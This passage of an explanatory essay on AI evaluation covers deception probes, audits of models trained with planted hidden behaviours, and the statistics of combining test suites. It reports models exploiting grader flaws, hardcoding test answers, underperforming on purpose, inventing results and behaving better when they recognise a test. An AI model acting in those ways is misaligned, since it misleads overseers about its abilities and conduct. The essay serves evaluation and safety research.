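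Researchers can keep a judge's mistakes out of the labels by assigning each label according to the prompt used, as Heidari and colleagues did with their pairs of prompts. But the probe then learns whatever distinguishes the two prompts, which may be narrower than the construct being measured. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes. Such probes also react to irrelevant patterns and flag answers that aren't deceptive.

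This makes new kinds of input a serious problem. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes reached a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on data like their training data. On two new datasets combined, the best probe reached 0.722.

The probes' scores depended heavily on the dataset. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain identical answers, and only the instructions differ. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar. In Roleplaying, the deception is in the answer itself, and the best probe scored only 0.706. A suite that used only AI Liar would have made the probes look almost perfect.

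A larger model may help, since Apollo's probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with Llama-3.3-70B. Matching the probe to the type of deception may also help. Natarajan and colleagues gained 0.032 in AUC from a single general probe, but estimated a possible gain of 0.108 from choosing the best probe for each type. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is what an evaluator could gain if they already knew which type of deception to expect. An evaluator can at least find out where a probe fails by testing it on held-out domains.

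Heidari and colleagues tested their probe on different data by having it separate real chat prompts from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. The AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for all six models. At some other layers it was below 0.5, so a probe at the wrong layer would have ranked tests as more realistic than real use. The researchers also compared the probe with a random direction, which makes it unlikely that a generic property of the activations explains the results. But MASK prompts differ from ordinary chats in many ways besides being tests, so the probe could still be responding partly to the style of the prompts.

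Names and descriptions of a model's activations can also introduce shared errors, because language models often write them. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read descriptions of Claude's activations, and Claude grouped the findings before people reviewed them. A provenance table would therefore list Claude several times. Training also doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, so a description could contain a plausible but false detail that a judge from the same model family might readily accept.

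Behavioural monitoring had also already flagged the transcripts in that analysis, which came mostly from an early version of the model. Such an analysis can help explain known problems, but it can't show how many problems the monitoring missed. Anthropic would need to analyse a random sample of unflagged transcripts too to find that out.

An evaluator can test a feature's name by using it to predict whether new inputs will activate the feature, including inputs that share the name's vocabulary but not its meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies by using other interpretability techniques and varying the prompts. Such checks are more convincing when the language model that writes the name doesn't also decide whether it fits.

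Even a correctly named pattern might have no effect on behaviour. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's score for each of 1,000 prompts with how clearly the model's output mentioned being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value for any model or layer, and for four of the six models its peak was lower than the peak for random directions. This may be partly because the models rarely mentioned being tested, as at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored zero.

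Steering gives more direct evidence of causation. When the researchers pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side, the average score for mentioning tests rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction can make a model talk about tests, but not that it normally does. Suppressing a pattern, as in the Mythos Preview experiment, is a better test of whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it. Steering can also damage a model. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some strengths and layers, so steering experiments need a control that applies a change of equal size in a random direction.

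### Audits of models with planted properties

Auditors' findings about a real model's hidden goals can't be checked against a known answer, so researchers train a model to have a known property and see whether auditors can find it.

In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the system that graded it in training, even by exploiting that system's flaws. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it did not find the objective. This result doesn't establish that access to the internals helped, because the successful teams could have relied on the training data instead. The sample is also small. If one of the four teams failed at random, it would be the team without access a quarter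 of the time.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison much larger by replacing human teams with an AI agent. The team built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Further training made the models less likely to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any matched the planted behaviour.

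| Tools added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write a user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the start of an answer supplied | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools were behavioural. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. After stronger training against confessing, internal tools made the results about 3.5 to 4 percentage points worse than ordinary chat alone.

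Two behaviours show the value and limits of internal access. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. Adding sparse features raised this to 8, and activation oracles, which answer questions about activations in plain language, raised it to 14. But the agent found it in 15 runs with a behavioural tool. Another group gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this, but with a behavioural tool it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

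The agent sometimes failed to use what its tools found. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests. Sparse features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. Planted behaviours may leave unusually clear internal traces, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, so internal tools could do worse on behaviours that arise naturally.

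Newer tools may change the comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given the team's text descriptions outperformed baselines when auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. However, tests on one model can't show how well a method works across the range of behaviours in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which behavioural access alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

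The AuditBench success rates don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a normal model, which is a major gap in this evidence. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and an audit with nine wrong guesses and one right one counted as a success. The poor results for honesty steering are concerning because steered models often admitted to problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

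The success rates don't measure independence either. The agent had ordinary chat in every condition, so the averages don't show whether internal and behavioural tools miss the same models. A better experiment would run each kind of tool alone, include unmodified models, and count joint failures, as Knight and Leveson did with their programs. If behavioural audits miss 40% of the planted behaviours and internal audits miss 60%, both would miss 24% if their failures were independent. A joint failure rate close to 40% would mean the internal audits catch almost nothing that the behavioural audits miss.

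### Reading agreement and disagreement

| | No internal warning | Internal warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Good behaviour** | The model may be safe, or both measures may have missed the problem | The model may be behaving well because it recognises the test, or the warning may be false |
| **Bad behaviour** | The model may have made a mistake, or the internal measure may have missed the cause | The model may have known that it was doing something wrong, or both measures may share an error |

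When internal evidence disagrees with a model's output, the disagreement can be especially informative about the cause of an error. If a model invents a result, a behavioural test shows only that the result is false. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1 found cases where the internal descriptions represented the material as invented, which suggests these were not honest mistakes.

When a model behaves well but its internals suggest evaluation awareness, the evaluator can suppress the internal pattern linked to that awareness or make the scenario more realistic. If the model still behaves well, awareness probably isn't the reason. If it behaves worse, and a random change of the same size to its internals doesn't have this effect, the difference in scores roughly estimates how much awareness had improved the original score.

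When behavioural tests and internal inspection both find no problem, how much their agreement tells us depends on what each would have missed. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous hidden behaviour, and behavioural tests miss 40% of such behaviours but never raise a false alarm. If the model passes the tests, that chance falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.90), or 4.3%.

Now suppose an internal measure misses half of the dangerous models and gives false alarms on 10% of safe ones. If its errors are independent of those in the behavioural tests, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 4.3% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or 2.4%. But if the measure misses 90% of the dangerous models that passed the behavioural tests, the chance stays at 4.3%. The measure would still look useful in a study of all dangerous models, because it would catch many that the behavioural tests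 had already caught.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The same caution applies to a clean internal result, especially if the developer has used the measure during training, because a model can learn to pass a probe without losing the property the probe was meant to detect. As with private test tasks, it makes sense to reserve at least one internal measure for the final evaluation.

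## How is a whole suite assembled and its results combined?

The design of a suite starts with the claim, because the claim determines what counts as an error. Take the claim "this model can complete week-long software projects unaided". A testable version might be:

Given a written brief and no further human help, the model delivers work the client would accept on at least 60% of new projects that would take an experienced engineer about 40 hours.

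The evaluator also has to specify the kinds of project, the harness and the spending limit. The construct is then the percentage of such projects that the model would complete, where completing a project means producing work that its maintainers would accept. Acceptance matters because METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed automatic tests.

### Choosing measures by how they fail

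| Candidate measure | Main errors | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| A. Public benchmark of long coding tasks, graded by tests | Tests pass work that a client would reject; leaked solutions | Too high |
| B. Second public benchmark, also graded by tests | The same | Too high |
| C. 100 newly written projects, graded by engineers who don't know who wrote the code | Few projects; reviewers with an unusual standard | Often too low |
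| D. Records of real projects that users gave the model | Users pick suitable projects and help along the way | Too high |
| E. Extrapolation from tasks of a few hours | Long projects may go wrong in new ways | Probably too high |

In a provenance table, A and B would have the same entry for grader and probably for leaks. C differs from them in both columns, and its most likely bias is in the opposite direction. The evaluator uses A, B and C for the score and keeps D to check that score later. B is the weakest choice, but it's cheap. If a model might underperform on purpose, the suite also needs an internal measure, because such a model would lower its score on A, B and C.

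### A small crossed study

Before paying for the full suite, the evaluator can vary one part of the measurement at a time. In this hypothetical study, 12 models each attempt 30 public projects and 30 new ones, and both the tests and the reviewers grade all 720 submissions. These are the average pass rates.

| | Tests | Reviewers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public projects | 61% | 46% | 15 |
| New projects | 55% | 42% | 13 |

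Each row compares two graders on the same work, so project difficulty can't explain why tests give scores about 14 points higher. Each column compares two sets of projects under one grader. Those differences are smaller and could come from leaks or difficulty, which the paired fresh-task design can help separate.

To estimate the error correlation, the evaluator needs to know whether tests overrate some models more than others, which the average gap does not show. If a model has an unusually large gap on the public projects and again on the new ones, one of the graders is making a lasting error about that model. The covariance of the two gaps across models estimates the variance of this lasting error. The model's ability cancels out because each gap is the difference between two grades for the same work.

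Suppose the covariance is 41 squared points, and rescoring by a second team suggests that 12 of this comes from the reviewers. The other 29 comes from the tests, and every measure that relies on similar tests shares it. If A and B have about 330 tasks each, random variation in the choice of tasks adds another 7 to each. A and B then each have an error variance of 36, which is a standard deviation of 6 points, and their errors have a correlation of 29/36, or about 0.8. C's error variance is also 36, with 12 from the reviewers and 24 from having only 100 projects, but it shares none of this with A and B.

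With 12 models and 30 projects per set, the figure of 41 would have a standard error of nearly 40. A small crossed study therefore estimates the average gap fairly well but the correlation badly. It is still worth running, but the evaluator should treat 0.8 as a working value and check whether the conclusion depends on it. The study also can't detect an error that tests and reviewers share, because such an error cancels out too.

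### Weighting by the inverse of the covariance matrix

The error covariance matrix Σ holds each measure's error variance on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 29 | 0 |
| B | 29 | 36 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Among all weighted averages whose weights add up to 1, the one with the smallest error variance has

weights = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

variance = 1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

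where 1 is a column of ones. In this case the calculation is short. A and B each get a raw weight of 1/(36 + 29) = 0.0154, and C gets 1/36 = 0.0278. Dividing by the total of 0.0585 gives 26% each for A and B and 47% for C. The variance is 1/0.0585 = 17, so the error is 4.1 points.

| Error correlation of A and B | Weight on C | Error, best weights | Error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
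| 0.4 | 41% | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 47% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.95 | 49% | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The weights improve the precision only slightly, and they don't depend much on the badly measured correlation. The matrix is more useful for calculating the error bar than for choosing the weights. Someone who assumed independence would report an error of 3.5 points when equal weights actually give 4.3. Equal weights on all three are slightly worse than dropping B, which would give 4.2.

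The formula can also produce negative weights. If B had an error of 8 points and A one of 4, with a correlation of 0.8, the best weights for the two alone would be 133% on A and −33% on B, so a better result on B would lower the estimate. Those weights are correct if the matrix is exactly right, but a matrix estimated from 12 models isn't, so it is safer to forbid negative weights or to average near-duplicates first.

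No set of weights can remove a bias that all the measures share. Suppose the written briefs in A, B and C are all clearer than those of real clients, which raises each score by 5 points. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted average is also 5 points too high. An evaluator who suspects a shared error but knows only that its standard deviation is about 5 points should add 5² = 25 to every cell of the matrix. This leaves the weights unchanged but raises the error of the combined score from 4.1 to √(17 + 25) = 6.5 points.

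### Where to spend the rest of the budget

Suppose the remaining money would pay for any one of these improvements, starting from an error of 4.13 points.

| Improvement | New error |
|---|---|
| Twice as many tasks in both A and B | 4.07 |
| More reviewers, halving the variance they add to C | 3.95 |
| Twice as many projects in C | 3.72 |
| A fourth measure with an independent error of 8 points | 3.67 |

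Doubling the tasks in A and B hardly helps, because most of their error comes from the tests. Adding the fourth measure helps the most, even though it is less accurate than any of the others, because the precisions (one divided by the variance) of independent measures add. The fourth measure might be D, the records of real projects, if someone could show that its errors are unrelated to the rest.

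### What to do when the measures disagree

The model under test now gets 74% on A, 72% on B and 56% on C. The weighted average is 65%, which seems to support the claim.

But A and B average 17 points more than C. Given the variances above, the standard deviation of that difference should be √(32.5 + 36), or 8.3 points, so chance would produce a gap this large only about 4% of the time. A model that scored 65% on all three measures would have the same average but no gap, so reporting only the average hides the evidence that one of the assumptions is wrong.

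In this case the crossed study offers an explanation, because tests scored the same work 14 points higher than reviewers did. The reviewers' standard is closer to the claim, which is about what clients would accept. Subtracting 14 points from A and B makes the three results 60%, 58% and 56%, and lowers their weighted average to 58%.

The drawback of the correction is that all three measures now depend on the reviewers. If the evaluator thinks the reviewers' overall standard could be off by about 3 points, the error becomes √(17 + 9) = 5.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. The results neither support nor refute the claim of 60%.

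Without a crossed study, the evaluator would have to swap one part at a time to see which change closes the gap. They would send some of A's submissions to reviewers, then run C's projects in A's harness. If neither change closes the gap, the measures may capture different constructs, and a narrower claim may be the only accurate one. Either way, it makes sense to publish the separate scores next to the combined one.

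### Any alarm, or all of them?

Safety decisions often use alarms instead of averages. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model with probability m, and r is the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

With m = 20%, this is 4% if the misses are independent. If r = 0.4, it is 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4%, which is 2.6 times as high.

The evaluator can stop a release if either test raises an alarm, or only if both do. The table assumes that each test also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models, and that the two tests' false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

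| Rule | Dangers missed, independent | Dangers missed, r = 0.4 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm counts | 4.0% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Both must agree | 36.0% | 29.6% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Correlated errors make both rules perform more like a single test, so the first rule catches fewer dangers and the second prevents fewer false alarms.

The choice depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common dangerous models are. If 1 model in 10 is dangerous and r = 0.4, acting on any alarm catches about 19 more dangerous models per 1,000 tested than requiring both tests to raise one, but it also stops about 51 more safe models. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous model is more than about 2.7 times as bad as stopping a safe one. False alarms become more likely as tests are added. Five independent tests would flag 23% of safe models,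 so an alarm should usually lead to an investigation rather than a final decision.

The rule also depends on who is making the claim. A company that advertises a model's ability to finish week-long projects should need all its measures to agree, while a regulator worried about that ability should take any one convincing result seriously.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure comes close to the claim in the example. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it for 228 software tasks. Engineers attempted each task, usually about four times, and the geometric mean of the successful times became its human time t. METR then fitted a curve for each model:

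log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success. With α = 4, β = 1 and t in minutes, p is 88% for a 4-minute task, 50% for a 16-minute task and 12% for a 64-minute one, so the time horizon is 16 minutes.

The same α and β also give an 80% horizon of 6 minutes, but this is not a separate measure because it comes from the same dataset. *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a METR note, warns that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one. Repeated runs of a model on the same task are not independent either. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent given the fitted curve.

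The times humans take to complete tasks can introduce a shared error. METR had no usable time from engineers' attempts for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version.

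The doubling time is stable because a constant factor cancels. If one model has a horizon of 4 hours and another, released four months later, has one of 8, dividing both by 2.3 gives 1.7 and 3.5 hours, and the horizon still doubles in four months. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but the public data can't test. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

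*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the factor of 2.3 in either direction also applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The data are therefore good evidence that horizons are growing fast, but they don't reliably show whether horizons have passed a 40-hour week.

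Estimates are also least precise at the top of the range, where few tasks are hard enough to show a model's limit. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Doublings in task length vary in how much difficulty they add. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the existing curve.

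Adding more tasks that software can score would not show whether models can do work that it can't, so METR added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models perform worse on hard-to-score tasks, but perhaps they are improving on them too, as Kinniment and colleagues report.

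For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR combined evidence from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use agents (*Progress Report March*, 2026). It concluded that agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but do much worse when a task needs strategic judgement. In the MirrorCode benchmark, for example, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they can finish some that would take people weeks. The evidence therefore supports a claim about week-long projects with a clear automatic check, but not yet about week-long projects in general. A single average over both kinds of task would have hidden this difference.

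### Pretraining loss and capability indices

Pretraining loss is a very different measure of progress. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Computing it requires no answer key or judge.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the losses of four OpenAI models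 next to their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, though the two have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

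*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports two further objections from Kaplan. Developers could easily avoid a limit by making the loss figure worse without making the model weaker. A limit on pretraining could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

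Loss and a capability index probably have fairly separate errors, since leaked benchmark answers and a lenient judge affect only the index. But they measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. Setting a limit on each and acting when a model crosses either one would work better. For example, with limits of 0.88 for loss and 145 for the index, GPT-4.5 would cross the loss limit and o3 would cross the index limit.

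### When developers optimise for the suite

A suite's errors can be independent when evaluators design it and become correlated later, because developers react to it. Suppose five measures have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 4 points. Developers then train their models heavily on tasks with automatic checks, which raises all five scores more than it raises real ability. If this excess varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the error correlation becomes 9/(16 + 9) = 0.36, and the five measures provide as much information as 2.0 independent ones.

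Reinforcement learning makes this likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures but warns that it may be less general than it looks, because tasks with easily checked answers are natural targets for this training. Small groups of tasks are especially easy to target, even by accident. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025, when leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's data included only 14 tasks of that length, and their topics were public.

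Selection alone can have the same effect. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the best average on the five measures. Before any training for the suite, the average has a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. The best of 20 averages is typically about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it about 3.3 points too high. Each of the five measures is then also 3.3 points too high on average, so their agreement seems to confirm the inflated result.

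A sixth measure that played no part in the choice would not have this bias, which is the main reason to hold some measures back. The held-back measure should be a different kind of measure from the others, and evaluators need to replace it once developers have used its results to choose or train models.

### Checking a suite against real outcomes

If a suite's results are to guide decisions, they should predict what happens outside the suite. Patel and colleagues call this predictive validity and propose ranking AI agents on one set of tasks, then checking whether the ranking holds on another. In the mildest version, the second set is a random sample of the same tasks, so a ranking that holds proves little. A harder version uses tasks about industrial chillers for the ranking and tasks about hydraulic pumps for the check. The hardest version rewords the tasks or adds irrelevant details. They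 have not yet run the full study that would show how well current rankings predict performance on other tasks.

Records of real work provide a more independent check, because clients and colleagues don't judge it by a benchmark's answer key. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons itself, and the tasks that staff give to AI may differ from METR's in many ways. Even so, a gap that large is a strong reason not to treat a horizon based on tidy tasks as a forecast for messy research work.

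Outcome data have their own errors, because users choose what to delegate and the developer usually owns the records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make the figures less dependent on its own account.

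In a randomised trial, people don't choose which model they use, so more skilled people are no more likely to get the better one. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot used only one task and, like coding benchmarks, it covered only work whose success can be measured automatically.

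Trials can also go wrong in ways that benchmarks don't. For example, people in the control group may secretly use AI, or the model may change during the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both problems and recommends fixing the model version and monitoring participants. It also sets a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims.

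METR's pilot measured people working with AI, while the claim in the example is about a model working alone. A trial of that claim could take real projects from clients and randomly assign each one to the model or to an engineer. The clients, who wouldn't know which had done the work, would decide whether to accept it. The acceptance rate for the engineers' work would show how strict the clients were, as the rate for human-written patches did in METR's study of maintainers. With 100 projects in each group and acceptance rates of about 60%, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of 7 points, so the trial could detect only large errors in the suite.
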